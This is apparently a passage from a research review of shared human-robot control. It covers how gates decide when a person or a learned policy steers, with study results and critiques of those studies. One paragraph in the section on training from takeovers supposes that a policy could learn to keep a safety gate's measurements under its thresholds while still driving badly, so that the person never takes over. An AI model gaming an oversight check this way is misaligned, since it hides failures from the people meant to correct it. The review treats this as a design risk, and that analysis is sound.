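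where $c_{\text{goal}}$ is confidence about the person's goal, $c_{\text{ability}}$ is confidence in the policy's ability, and $d$ runs from 0 when the two commands point the same way to 1 when they are opposed. The system estimates ability by sampling four possible movements from the policy and measuring how far they spread and how jerky they are. Suppose the goal is almost certain ($c_{\text{goal}} = 0.95$), ability is low ($c_{\text{ability}} = 0.2$) and the commands agree. The policy then gets a weight of 0.26. A system that ignored ability would give it 0.94.

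Twelve people used the arm to move and stack blocks, half the time with objects or conditions outside the policy's training. They succeeded in 83% of trials without help, in 44% when the policy's weight depended on the goal alone, and in 92% when it also depended on ability. With a fixed equal blend, they succeeded in only 10%. The improvement from 83% to 92% is weak evidence of augmentation because it amounts to four trials out of 48. Practice may also explain it, since everyone did the unaided trials first, and the study didn't test the policy alone. The drop to 44% is much larger, and an alternating gate that considered only the goal could do even worse because it would give the policy full control.

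### Measuring progress

An uncertainty score comes from one particular policy, so thresholds set on it may stop working when the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by measuring the robot's progress instead. A separate pretrained model uses the camera images and the written instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The gate then checks these estimates for two patterns over time.

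It uses Spearman's rank correlation between progress and time, which is +1 if progress rises throughout a window, −1 if it falls throughout, and near 0 if it has no trend. The gate calls the person if either condition holds:

- Over the last 75 estimates, the correlation is below −0.9 and progress has dropped by at least 0.05 from its peak. This catches sudden failures, such as a cup slipping from the gripper.
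- Over the last 225 estimates, the correlation is below 0. This catches a robot that is stuck, for instance because it keeps missing its grasp.

Tests of the gate covered four simulated household tasks, with 150 runs of each. The gate's score was the average of two rates: the share of failed runs in which it triggered a request for help and the share of successful runs in which it did not. With its limits tuned to each task, the gate scored at least 96% on all four, higher than any of the five other gates tested. Limits tuned on a single task did not transfer reliably to others, but limits tuned on three tasks together worked about as well on the fourth as limits tuned for it.

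The gate's main weakness is that it reacts only after something has gone wrong. A stuck robot may carry on for several seconds before the gate detects a stall in its long window. That delay is tolerable when the robot is handling a slice of bread, but not when the failure is sudden or hard to reverse, as in a car. In the tests on a real arm, Li and colleagues counted a run as a team success if an observer judged that a person could still have recovered when the gate fired. Those scores therefore leave out any mistakes the person would have made after taking over.

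### Comparing the value of two actions

Uncertainty and progress gates monitor the policy, on the assumption that the person would do better. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), which monitors the person instead. The person, or pilot, steers by default, and a learned copilot replaces the pilot's command only when its own would be better whatever the pilot is trying to do.

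They build the system in three steps. First, they train an expert policy by reinforcement learning with the goal visible. Second, they record ten million of the expert's moves, delete the goal from the records, and train the copilot on them. The copilot is a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy data back into clean data. It adds some noise to the pilot's command and then cleans the result into something the expert might have done, so its suggestion keeps part of the pilot's intention. Third, they add the gate. For each possible goal $g$ in the set $G$, it compares the value of the copilot's action $a_c$ with that of the pilot's action $a_p$:

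$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\operatorname{sign}\big[Q(s,a_c\mid g)-Q(s,a_p\mid g)\big] .$$

$Q(s,a\mid g)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert policy steer towards $g$. The copilot acts only if $A=1$, meaning its action is better for every goal.

Suppose a spacecraft could be heading for any of nine landing pads. If the pilot thrusts left, the copilot may have a better action for eight of the pads but a worse one for the ninth. Then $A$ is 7/9 and the pilot keeps control. If the craft is about to flip over, stopping the rotation is better for all nine pads, so the copilot acts.

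The rule depends on accurate values and on a set of possible goals that includes the real one. McMahan and colleagues found that the values were poor in unfamiliar states unless the expert's training had started from many random positions. The values also assume that the expert will steer after the current step, when the pilot usually will, so a manoeuvre that is safe only if the expert is flying can look better than it is. The rule also can't correct a pilot who flies competently towards the wrong pad, because the pilot's commands are good for one of the possible goals.

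McMahan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the team's expected return $J$:

$$J_{\text{team}} \ge J_{\text{pilot}} - \omega R\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2} D .$$

Here $\omega$ is the copilot's rate of intervention, weighted towards states where the pilot and copilot differ most, and $D$ is the average difference between their choices, which ranges from 0 to 2. $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the pilot is nearly optimal, the copilot almost never intervenes, so $\omega$ approaches 0, and the team does no worse than the pilot.

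The bound is of little use for moderately skilled pilots. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the squared term is about 9,800, while total returns can differ by at most $100R$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\omega D$ is below about 0.01, which would mean the copilot hardly ever intervenes or hardly ever differs from the pilot.

A matching bound compares the team with the copilot, replacing $\omega$ with $1-\omega$. According to the paper, it guarantees that a team with a very poor pilot does at least as well as the copilot. The proof assumes that whenever the copilot holds back, the pilot's action is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal. The gate doesn't ensure this, because it also holds the copilot back when the pilot's action is better for only one goal, which may not be the real one. The guarantee therefore needs a stronger condition, such as a pilot whose actions are bad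 for all goals, and neither bound guarantees synergy.

The main experiments use Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a rocket between two flags. The landing site appears at random in one of nine places. Some simulated pilots were versions of the expert that McMahan and colleagues had spoiled, either with random commands or by repeating the previous command. Eight people without experience of the game also took part, playing 90 rounds under each condition without knowing which condition they were in. The table gives the share of rounds that ended in a landing between the flags:

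| Pilot | Alone | Copilot always on | Copilot with value gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert program | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Program with random commands | 21% | 75% | 83% |
| Program with repeated commands | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| Eight people | 14% | 68% | 92% |

The results with people are strong evidence of augmentation and show why switching can work better than constant help. The always-on copilot reduced crashes from 86% to 4%, and the gated copilot reduced them to 8%, but the always-on copilot often kept people from landing or brought them down outside the flags. The gated copilot acted mostly at the start, when a random push unsettled the rocket, and near touchdown.

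The human study has no AI-only arm. The expert program, which observes the landing site, succeeds every time, so a machine with that information would beat the team. Without it, a machine could pick the right site at most about one time in nine. The team therefore probably achieves synergy when the person knows the goal and the machine does not, but not otherwise.

This form of alternation also avoids much of the usual disruption of handover. The gate can change its choice at every time step, but the pilot keeps steering throughout, so they don't have to work out what is happening when they regain control. The results may not apply to systems in which the person does something else while the machine drives.

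### Learned managers

A value gate needs a trustworthy value for each single action. A manager can instead learn from whole runs which party to put in charge. The manager in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, which produced synergy between simulated drivers with different blind spots, makes a decision only when the car breaks a limit on speed or distance. It then picks a driver, possibly the same one again, who continues until the next breach. The best value it can expect from a breach in state $s_j$ is

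$$V^*(s_j)=\max_d \sum_k b^{\,d}_{jk}\,\big[R+\gamma V^*(s_k)\big] ,$$

where $b^{\,d}_{jk}$ is the chance that, with driver $d$ in control, the next breach or the end of the trip comes in state $s_k$. The manager doesn't need the drivers' individual actions or their own measures of success, so it can work with drivers who want different things or perceive the road differently.

The reward $R$, given at the end of a trip, is 1 for reaching the destination minus a penalty for breaches. The penalty weights are 5 for speeding, 20 for coming too close to another vehicle and 75 for a collision. The manager therefore learns to avoid drivers who will soon cause any of these breaches, not just collisions.

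Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024), in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, tested the same kind of manager in grid mazes small enough to compute the best possible choices. The team members were trained programs with different tolerances for risk, and the manager stepped in when one came within a set distance of a square that would end the run. In most cases the manager's choices were optimal or nearly so, in both route length and the number of times it had to choose. These results show that the learning method works when the team members behave consistently, but they provide little evidence about how it would work with people.

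Such a manager would be much harder to train with real people. In the driving simulation, it collects trips by each driver alone, then trips with random choices of driver, and then learns from many more trips. A real driver couldn't safely provide all the failures that this training includes. If the driver later improves or becomes tired, the learned choices may be out of date. The manager may also act too late. A driver's chance to brake may come before the car breaks any limit, and by the time the manager can choose, it may be too late for either driver to avoid a collision.

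### Modelling the person

Costen and colleagues address changes in the person directly. Their gate infers the person's hidden condition from the results, as in the drone example above. With a probability $b$ that the person is alert (90% good photos) rather than tired (30%), their chance of a good photo is

$$0.9b + 0.3(1-b) ,$$

which is higher than the software's 60% only if $b$ is above 0.5. In that example, one bad photo left $b$ just above 0.5 and a second took it well below, so a gate that considered only the next photo would switch to the software after the second.

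The full method looks further ahead by simulating many possible futures. It includes the chance that the person gets tired with each task, which is $1-(1/2)^{1/n}$ if half of all operators are tired after $n$ tasks. For $n=7$, this is about 9% per task. Costen and colleagues also tested the effect of assuming the wrong $n$ by planning for $n=7$ and then simulating operators who tired sooner or later. A gate with a fixed schedule used much more fuel when operators tired early, because it kept giving them control. The gate that updated its estimate came closer to the best achievable result, because repeated bad photos revealed the fatigue.

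The hidden condition can also be the person's skill. In a second test, the gate chose who would take each shot in the video game *Angry Birds*. Either a strong or a weak program stood in for the person, and the gate inferred which from the results. Updating this estimate helped when there was real uncertainty about the player's skill, but made little difference when nearly all players were strong or nearly all were weak.

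The method assumes that designers know how well a person performs in each condition. For *Angry Birds*, this information came from recordings of 150 games by each program. A more basic limitation is that the gate gets evidence about the person's condition only while the person is steering, so it gets none after switching to the software. This doesn't matter in the drone example, because tired operators never recover. In practice people rest and can recover, and the gate would have to choose when to try them again without new evidence.

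### Weighing the cost of a switch

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, combine the value of each party's control with the cost of switching and the chance that the person will step in. Let $\Delta$ be the expected future cost if the machine steers next, minus the expected future cost if the person does, so a positive $\Delta$ favours the person. Each switch has a cost $h$ for the person, for example in attention, and a cost $a$ for the machine. (This $h$ is unrelated to the share of correct calls in the worked example.) The chance that the person goes through with an override that the machine has not requested is $p$.

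When the machine is steering, there are three options. Compared with leaving it in control, they change the expected cost as follows:

- The machine stays in control: no change.
- The person overrides the machine: $h - p\Delta$.
- Both agree on a handover: $h + a - \Delta$.

When the machine is steering, an override by the person avoids the machine's switching cost, $a$, but happens only with probability $p$. An override is better than leaving the machine in control when the person's advantage, $\Delta$, exceeds $h/p$, where $h$ is the person's switching cost. An agreed handover is better than an override when $\Delta$ exceeds $a/(1-p)$. When the person is steering, control passes to the machine only by agreement, and only if the machine's advantage is at least $h+a$.

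Banik and Hovakimyan use $h=0.3$ and $a=0.2$. (In their model all costs grow with the square of the distance from the target state, so these are costs per unit of that square.) If $p=0.7$, the person should override once $\Delta$ reaches about 0.43, and the two should agree on a handover above about 0.67. In the other direction, the person should hand over when the machine is better by 0.5 or more. Between these limits, whoever is steering should continue, which is again hysteresis, but here it follows from the costs. The best option in each row below is the one with the lowest number:

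| $\Delta$ | Machine stays | Person overrides | Agreed handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.30 |

The limit for an override is lower when the person is more attentive, and at $p=0.9$ it falls to 0.33. Below $p = h/(h+a)$, which is 0.6 here, an override is never the best option, because it too often takes up the person's attention without the person taking control. The sensible rule is then to agree on a handover only once $\Delta$ exceeds $h+a = 0.5$. At $p=0.3$, however, the paper's printed rule prescribes a handover once $\Delta$ passes 0.29, although by the paper's own cost table a handover loses more than it gains until $\Delta$ reaches 0.5.

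The test is a simulation of a drone descending to a target height, with one controller standing in for the person and another for the machine. The switching model had an average total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for the simulated person alone and 45.6 for the machine alone. This is synergy, but the improvement over the simulated person is only 6%. A simpler gate that gave the person control whenever the drone was far from its target averaged 55.3, worse than either controller alone.

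The test lasts three seconds, divided into 30 steps, and the model switched control an average of 1.8 times in that period. People could hardly hand over control that quickly. The simulation also gave the model the exact costs and the value of $p$ at each moment. In use, the system would have to estimate $p$ from how often the person had overridden it before. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet tested this model with real operators.

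### The gates compared

| Gate | Example | Rule | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt and discrepancy | Menda and colleagues | Policy steers while its networks agree and its command is close to the expert's | Unfamiliar states are the dangerous ones | The networks agree on a wrong action |
| Novelty or risk | Hoque and colleagues | Person steers when either exceeds its limit | The budget for help matches the need | Too many calls for a good policy, too few for a bad one |
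| Progress | Li and colleagues | Person steers when progress drops or stalls | Failures become visible in time to recover | Sudden or irreversible harm |
| Value of actions | McMahan and colleagues | Copilot acts when its action is better for every goal | Accurate values and a complete set of goals | A human error that would suit another goal |
| Learned manager | Fuchs and colleagues | Picks the party with the best expected outcome after a breach | Both parties behave as they did in training | The breach comes too late, or the person changes |
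| Model of the person | Costen and colleagues | Picks a party according to the person's estimated condition | Known performance in each condition | The person's condition changes while the machine steers |
| Switching costs | Banik and Hovakimyan | Switches when the expected saving exceeds the cost | Known costs and a known chance of override | Wrong estimates cause needless or missed switches |

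The first three gates decide when the policy needs help without checking whether the person can give it. The other four account for the person's actions or performance, but they need much more information. Of these four, only McMahan and colleagues' gate is supported by an experiment with people.

### When takeovers become training data

Each takeover shows what a person would do in a situation that was difficult for the policy. DAgger-style systems add these corrections to the training data and retrain the policy. Li and colleagues did this on a real Franka arm with four tasks, including stacking blocks and taking bread from a toaster. After two rounds, the policy's average success rate without human help rose from 49% to 64% with the progress gate, compared with 53% with Hoque and colleagues' gate and 55% with a gate that measures the policy's uncertainty. The difference between the progress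 gate and the uncertainty gate is seven runs out of 80, which could be due to chance.

As the policy improves, a gate that used to help can start to lower the success rate. In the worked example, the imperfect gate raised the success rate from 84% to 88.4%. If training on takeovers then raises the policy's own success in ambiguous situations from 40% to 70%, the policy alone succeeds 90% of the time. The team with the same gate succeeds 89.6% of the time, because a correct call to the person now adds only 5 points to the chance of success, while a false alarm still subtracts 15. The gate should now call the person less often, or not at all.

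Retraining can also change the scale of an uncertainty score, so an old limit no longer marks the same level of danger. Resetting the limit requires new runs of the updated policy. In their simulations, Li and colleagues gave three competing gates 50 extra runs after each round to reset their limits. They left those gates out of the tests on the real arm because limits set from only 20 runs were too unstable. The progress gate kept the same limits throughout. It also tends to call the human less often as the policy improves, because it responds to visible failures.

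The gate also determines which mistakes the policy can learn to correct. If the gate misses a certain kind of error, nobody takes over, and no correction enters the dataset. More rounds of training may then improve the policy where the gate already worked well but leave its undetected errors in place.

The learning algorithm determines how the policy's overridden commands affect its training. Hoque and colleagues train the policy only to imitate the person's actions, so its own commands don't affect that training directly. Reinforcement learning has to assign the reward to some action. Suppose a policy approaches a bend too fast, the person takes over and brakes, and the car gets through safely. If the training record lists braking as the action, the policy can learn that braking works. If it lists the policy's original command, the reward reinforces speeding, and the policy may come to rely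 on takeovers. If takeovers reduce the reward, for example by causing delays, the policy may also learn to avoid them, either by driving better or by choosing actions that keep the gate's measurements within their limits while driving just as badly.

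## Does sharing control help when the person's goal is hidden or the scene is unfamiliar?

When only the person knows the goal or recognizes the scene, the person and the policy tend to fail for different reasons. For example, the person knows which cup to pick up but has trouble moving a robot arm precisely with a gamepad, while the policy moves the arm well but may reach for the wrong cup. Their errors should therefore overlap little, and the person can usually see when the policy is heading for the wrong object, so the person is good at deciding which of them should have control. Sharing control should be most likely to produce synergy under these conditions. Almost all the evidence in this section comes from people sharing control of a machine, not from people taking advice.

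### A copilot that can't see the landing site

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a learned copilot whose only clue to the goal is the person's actions. Earlier systems usually needed a list of possible goals and a model of how people steer towards them. Reddy and colleagues used the game Lunar Lander, where McMahan and colleagues later tested their value gate. The copilot receives the rocket's position, speed and angle and the player's current command, but not the landing site.

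During training, the copilot loses reward for speed and tilt, earns a large bonus when the rocket lands at the right site, and pays a large penalty for a crash. A command to thrust left suggests that the site is on the left, so a copilot that uses commands as clues earns more. It then accepts any action $a$ that satisfies

$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\lambda)\,Q'(s,a^*) ,$$

where $Q'$ is an action's estimated value minus that of the worst action available, $a^*$ is the best action, and $\lambda$ is the tolerance for imperfect commands. Among the acceptable actions, the copilot carries out the one closest to the player's command. Suppose the best action is worth 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, so that any action worth at least 4 is acceptable. A command worth 5 goes through unchanged, but the copilot replaces one worth 3. With $\lambda$ at 1 the player always has control, and with $\lambda$ at 0 the copilot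 does.

People steer by watching what their commands do. If the copilot always takes the best action, even when that means repeatedly ignoring those commands, the commands become worse clues to the person's goal.

Twelve people played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, and the copilot also played alone. The teams landed at the right site significantly more often than either the players or the copilot did alone, which is synergy. They also crashed more often than the copilot alone. In a simulation, the copilot alone crashed in 16% of rounds but landed at the right site in less than 3%. Adding a simulated pilot with slow reactions, which succeeded in 15% of rounds alone, raised the success rate to 29% and the crash rate to 19%. By these figures, a crash would have to be almost nine times as bad as a landing is good before the copilot did better alone.

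A smaller study used a real four-rotor drone, or quadrotor, which had to land on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot had the pad's location but no information about which object the person had to film. Control strictly alternated, with the person's command taking effect while they pressed a key and the copilot steering when they pressed nothing. People tended to turn the drone towards the object first and then let the copilot fly it to the pad. The teams again succeeded more often than the person or the copilot alone, but crashed more often than the copilot alone. The study had only four participants, and Reddy and colleagues call its evidence mainly anecdotal.

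Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained a copilot without using the person's goal. The copilot adds a correction to the person's command, and learns to make that correction as small as possible while keeping the expected reward for safe flight above a set level. With its help, sixteen people landed successfully in about 90% of Lunar Lander rounds and did significantly better than they did without it (augmentation). The same copilot also helped them fly to a point in mid-air, a task it had never trained on. The study didn't test the copilot alone, so it can't show whether shared control outperforms both the person and the copilot on their own (synergy).

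The results were weaker when another 16 people flew a simulated drone. Eleven of them crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. Participants often said the copilot steadied the drone by overriding their commands, and more runs timed out. In tests with simulated pilots, one copilot reduced a slow-reacting pilot's crash rate from 23% to 1% but also reduced its success rate from 68% to 6%. A copilot that only avoids danger can keep the pilot from reaching the target.

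### A pretrained robot arm in unfamiliar scenes

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct test of alternating control with a modern pretrained policy. They compared their three sharing rules: takeover, in which the gamepad command replaces the policy's; equal blending of the two commands; and blending weighted by how closely the commands agree.

Fourteen people used a simulated arm to put cups on plates and objects in drawers, and 13 of them also did the cup-stacking and pen tasks on the real arm. They made three attempts at each task with each sharing rule and three by teleoperation, in which they steered the whole time. They had three minutes to practise in each setting and didn't know which rule was active. An attempt failed if it took more than 30 seconds in simulation or 50 seconds on the real arm, or if a real object fell over. A standard questionnaire measured workload from 0 to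 100, where lower is better.

| | Success, real arm | Success, simulation | Workload, real arm | Workload, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Teleoperation | 34.5% | 44.0% | 53.8 | 49.0 |
| Takeover | 77.4% | 65.5% | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| Equal blending | 64.3% | 44.0% | 38.5 | 53.1 |
| Agreement-weighted blending | 67.2% | 75.0% | 41.2 | 31.1 |

On the real arm, all three ways of sharing control beat both the policy and teleoperation by wide, statistically significant margins, which is strong evidence of synergy. Takeover, the purest form of alternating control, had the highest success rate. People steered less than half the time. Zhou and colleagues report no test comparing the sharing rules with each other, so their ranking could be due to chance.

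In simulation, only agreement-weighted blending significantly improved on teleoperation. Takeover's advantage of more than 21 points narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.067$) and is only suggestive with 14 people. Equal blending was no better than teleoperation and no less tiring, probably because one task required a long movement directly opposite to the policy's. If the person pushes at full strength and the policy commands 80% of full strength in the opposite direction, the equal blend moves the arm at a tenth of full speed, and time runs out. Takeover ignores the policy's command here, and agreement weighting reduces the policy's share to almost nothing.

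### What a weak policy can contribute

The policy's 8.3% is a very low bar for the AI-only arm. Any useful form of sharing would clear it, so the claim of synergy rests on beating the person. It may also seem odd that such a poor policy could more than double the person's success rate. Some invented numbers show how this can happen in a task with two stages:

| | Reaches for the right cup | Then completes the grasp | Whole task |
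|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Person alone | 95% | 35% | 33% |
| Person reaches, policy grasps | 95% | 80% | 76% |

A score for the whole task hides the policy's skill at grasping, because the policy rarely gets to use it on the right cup.

Zhou and colleagues didn't measure the stages separately, but another of their tests fits this explanation. When they moved a packet of cream cheese at least 15 cm from its usual place in the policy's training data, the policy put it in the basket in 23% of attempts. With guidance from an expert user, it succeeded in over 93%. The person seems to help largely by steering the arm back to a position from which the policy can finish the task.

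The policy also fails often on tasks outside the user study. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the same base model succeeded in 47% of 667 runs. But the study's conditions also put the person at a disadvantage, with little practice, a webcam view and a short time limit. Successful teleoperation of the real arm took 42 seconds on average, close to the 50-second limit, so some failed attempts may just have been too slow. Part of the benefit of sharing control may therefore be speed.

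Tests with two experts show what happens when the person or the policy is stronger:

| Test | Policy alone | Expert alone | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated tasks in altered scenes | 15.0% | 98.8% | 92.6–97.4% |
| Three tasks on the real arm, expert in the same room | 27% | 100% | 93–98% |
| Simulated kitchen tasks | 91.3% | 47.4% (86.8% with triple the time) | 94.9% |

In the first two tests, the expert alone was nearly perfect and sharing slightly lowered the success rate. In the altered scenes, successful shared attempts were still much faster, averaging 11 to 13 seconds, compared with 46 seconds for the expert alone and 31 for the policy alone. On the real arm, where the expert could judge depth directly, sharing was significantly faster than teleoperation in only one of the three tasks.

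In the kitchen test, Zhou and colleagues paired an expert with a strong policy on 30 chains of five subtasks, in which an early mistake could spoil later subtasks. The policy alone completed 19 chains, and the team completed 23 using agreement-weighted blending. That difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for synergy is therefore strong when both parties struggle alone, but weak when either already performs well.

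One man with quadriplegia, an experienced robot user who worked the controls with his shoulders, also tested the system. On the real arm, sharing control shortened his task times by 15.5% without changing his success rate, but he still preferred to control the arm himself.

The best division of work depends on where the policy fails. Song and colleagues argue that pretrained models often choose the right object and move towards it sensibly, then fail at contact because they are slightly off. Their robot therefore does the reaching, and the person helps with grasping and releasing, the reverse of the invented example above. The gate calls the person when a wrist-camera detector predicts contact and the policy is also about to open or close the gripper. The person can also step in at any time by moving the joystick.

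In one experiment, the user saw a picture of how the objects on a table should end up, and the robot did not. Sharing control significantly improved success over the policy alone and reduced workload compared with teleoperation. During the person's turn, the robot treated the joystick command as evidence of what the person wanted and generated a movement that fit both the command and its own training. The study therefore doesn't isolate the effect of alternating control.

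People can also need help with practised movements. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), people used a robot for three delicate assembly tasks, including fitting gears together. They knew what they wanted to do but often failed because of small misalignments that were hard to see or correct through the interface. A learned copilot that corrected their commands made them faster and more successful, which is evidence of augmentation.

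### Adjusting help to uncertainty about the goal

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, estimate the person's goal and use the estimate to decide how much to help. Their system, called BRACE, blends commands. It begins with the same probability for every possible goal $g$ and updates these after each input:

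$$P(g\mid \text{inputs}) \propto P(g)\prod_j e^{-10\,(0.7\,\theta_j+0.3\,d_j)} .$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle, in radians, between input $j$ and the direction that leads to the goal, and $d_j$ measures how far the strength of the input is from ideal. Suppose two targets are equally likely, and the person pushes the stick in a direction 6 degrees off target A and 29 degrees off target B, with a strength that suits both equally. That push raises the probability of A from 50% to about 94%, although BRACE then smooths its estimates, which reduces the effect of any one input.

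A neural network sets the policy's share of the command, $\alpha$, using these probabilities and the positions of the cursor and nearby obstacles. Because BRACE uses the whole set of probabilities, it can help less when the most likely goal has a probability of 55% than when it has 95%. Many earlier systems act only on the most likely goal and may help equally firmly in both cases. In the user study, $\alpha$ averaged about 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to about 0.74 as the goal became clearer. It was also high near obstacles and in narrow gaps.

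The goal estimator and the network that sets $\alpha$ train together, so when a wrong estimate leads to a collision, the lost reward changes the estimator as well as the amount of help. In a comparison of training methods, the system succeeded in 94.9% of trials when the two kept training together and in 81.5% when the estimator stayed fixed after its initial training.

Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the best $\alpha$ falls as uncertainty about the goal increases and rises as obstacles leave less room. The proof assumes that extra help is worth more for the person's real goal than on average across all possible goals. This assumption is reasonable for a competent policy but may not hold for one that handles the real goal badly.

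In the main study, 12 people used a game controller to move a cursor to a target past obstacles. They tried five forms of control, with 72 trials of each:

| Form of control | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 72.1% | 8.4 s |
| Person sets $\alpha$ by hand | 86.8% | 4.5 s |
| Reddy and colleagues' copilot | 89.8% | 5.6 s |
| McMahan and colleagues' value gate | 92.5% | 5.1 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.3 s |

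This is good evidence of augmentation. The success rate was 26 percentage points higher with help than without, a relative increase of 36.3%, which is the paper's headline figure. The interface also showed people which goal BRACE had inferred and how much help it was giving, which may have contributed to the result.

The study can't establish synergy because it never tested the policy alone. In a separate test, the full policy succeeded in 100% of trials alone, compared with 98.2% as part of BRACE. It almost certainly knew the target, so that test removed the difficulty that makes the person useful. When Farhadi and colleagues weakened the policy so that it succeeded in only 63% to 82% of trials alone, BRACE raised the success rate to between 91% and 94%. They don't report how often the human side succeeded alone in this test, so synergy is plausible but unproven.

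The three layouts in the cursor study differed in how easily people's targets could be confused, but the published results combine them. Results by level of ambiguity come from a different test, a maze with 15 possible goals, some close together. It compares BRACE with a version that acts only on the most likely goal. BRACE's success rate was 1.1% higher when the goal was fairly clear, 4.3% higher when it was very uncertain, and 13.1% higher in scenes with several competing targets. Using the probabilities of all the goals therefore matters more as ambiguity grows. The maze test doesn't measure whether the advantage of sharing control over working alone also grows as the goal becomes harder to infer.

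### Why blending won one comparison and takeover another

Farhadi and colleagues advise designers to blend the person's and the policy's commands for fluid movements, not just switch between them. Yet takeover had the highest success rate on Zhou and colleagues' real arm. The two results are compatible because the policies differ. BRACE estimates the goal from the person's inputs and changes the policy's target to match, so both commands soon point to the same place. Zhou and colleagues' policy doesn't estimate the goal, so it can continue towards the wrong object however hard the person pushes, and averaging the two commands then wastes the person's effort.

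Blending also helps when the person's commands are erratic but aim at the right target. In one of Farhadi and colleagues' simulations, a pilot whose commands contained a lot of random noise steered a two-jointed arm toward targets. The pilot reached 2.4 targets per minute alone, 3.7 with the value gate and 4.8 with BRACE. Averaging cancels some of the noise, whereas a gate that leaves the pilot in control passes all of it to the arm. None of these comparisons isolates blending, because BRACE and the value gate also differ in how they use information about the goal.

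A system that adjusts its help to uncertainty can still intervene when users don't want it to. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a navigation system that gives little help in open space and more near obstacles or a predicted goal. Users liked the overall level of help but noted that the system sometimes overrode their commands, which left 2.7% of runs unfinished.

### The cost of telling robots what you want

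A person can reveal a hidden goal by giving instructions, but this takes attention away from the task. Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, tested this in a virtual-reality game. Twenty-five experienced gamers collected treasure in a city while avoiding pursuers. Three drones searched the streets and marked possible pursuers on a small map. The player and the software could share control of where the drones searched, but the drones never moved the player, so for the player's own movements the study is closer to a test of advice than of shared control.

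The experiment compared four ways of directing the drones with playing without any:

| Who directed the drones | How | Change in score compared with no drones |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Draws a route for each drone | None detected ($P=0.84$) |
| Person | Shades areas for the drones to search | None detected ($P=0.78$) |
| Person and software | An equal mix of the person's priorities and the software's | Higher ($P=0.031$) |
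| Software | Chooses the areas by itself | None detected ($P=0.97$) |

Redirecting all three drones by drawing routes took 12 separate actions, while shading an area took three. When the drones needed fewer instructions, players made better decisions about where to go, and their heart rates suggested that they had more mental capacity to spare. Yet fully autonomous drones didn't raise the score. The software had no information about where the player intended to go next, so it couldn't search the places that mattered most. The equal mix required little effort but still let the player indicate where they intended to go.

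The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a higher score is weak. Schlafly and colleagues made four comparisons with the no-drone condition and don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a $P$ value below 0.0125, and the shared version's is not that low. The drones couldn't collect treasure themselves, so the study could only test for augmentation.

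### People steer differently when they have help

*Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) shows that people steer differently when they have help, at least in simple tasks, although many systems that infer goals assume they don't. In the first experiment, 24 people used arrow keys to move a fast, spiked ball around a screen and pop bubbles. They played once without help, once with an equal blend of their input and the software's, and once with the software steering and using their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted.

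People popped more bubbles with more help, but they also steered differently. Without help, they aimed carefully and changed direction often. With the blend, many steered roughly towards a cluster of bubbles and left the precise movements to the software. When the software did all the steering, many pressed keys at random or hardly pressed any, so their inputs were no longer a good guide to what they wanted. This did no harm because every bubble earned the same number of points. If only one bubble had counted, the software would have lost its main clue to which one it was.

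In the second experiment, 30 passers-by used a joystick to guide a robot arm over one of two cups of sweets. The software blended their commands with a pull towards points where there was no cup. To hold the arm still above a cup, a person had to push against this pull. A goal estimator based on how people steer without assistance would wrongly infer from that push that the person wanted to go the other way.

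With equal weights, people grasped a cup in 35% of their first 120 attempts. The experimenters then adjusted the difficulty to each person's results. People who had struggled got 80% of the control and a slower arm, and they succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Five people who had done well got 20% of the control and a faster arm, and still succeeded in 10 of 20. Overall, people did slightly better in the later attempts at each level than in the earlier ones. Participants described testing how the arm responded and finding positions where it would stay steady. The study shows that people can partly compensate for bad help, but it had no condition without the misleading pull, so it doesn't show how much the bad help hurt their performance.

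A limited policy can also become more useful as the user adapts. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a robotic hand worn on the forearm. The wearer moves it near a tool, a learned policy grasps the tool, and the wearer then operates it by nodding. Forty-four people completed five household and workshop tasks three times, each time with a different version of the policy. Their average time fell by 23% from the first round to the third, with most of the improvement coming by the second. The average times for the fastest and slowest versions differed by only about 12%, which could be chance.

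The version trained on the narrowest range of backgrounds had the highest success rate, at 94%, compared with about 84% for the other two. Koczy and colleagues suggest that it attempted a grasp only when the view closely matched its training, so people learned to position the hand more carefully. If so, the wearers handled unfamiliar scenes by moving the hand until the view resembled the policy's training data. The study did not test people on the tasks without the policy, so it can't separate learning to work with the hand from ordinary practice at the tasks.

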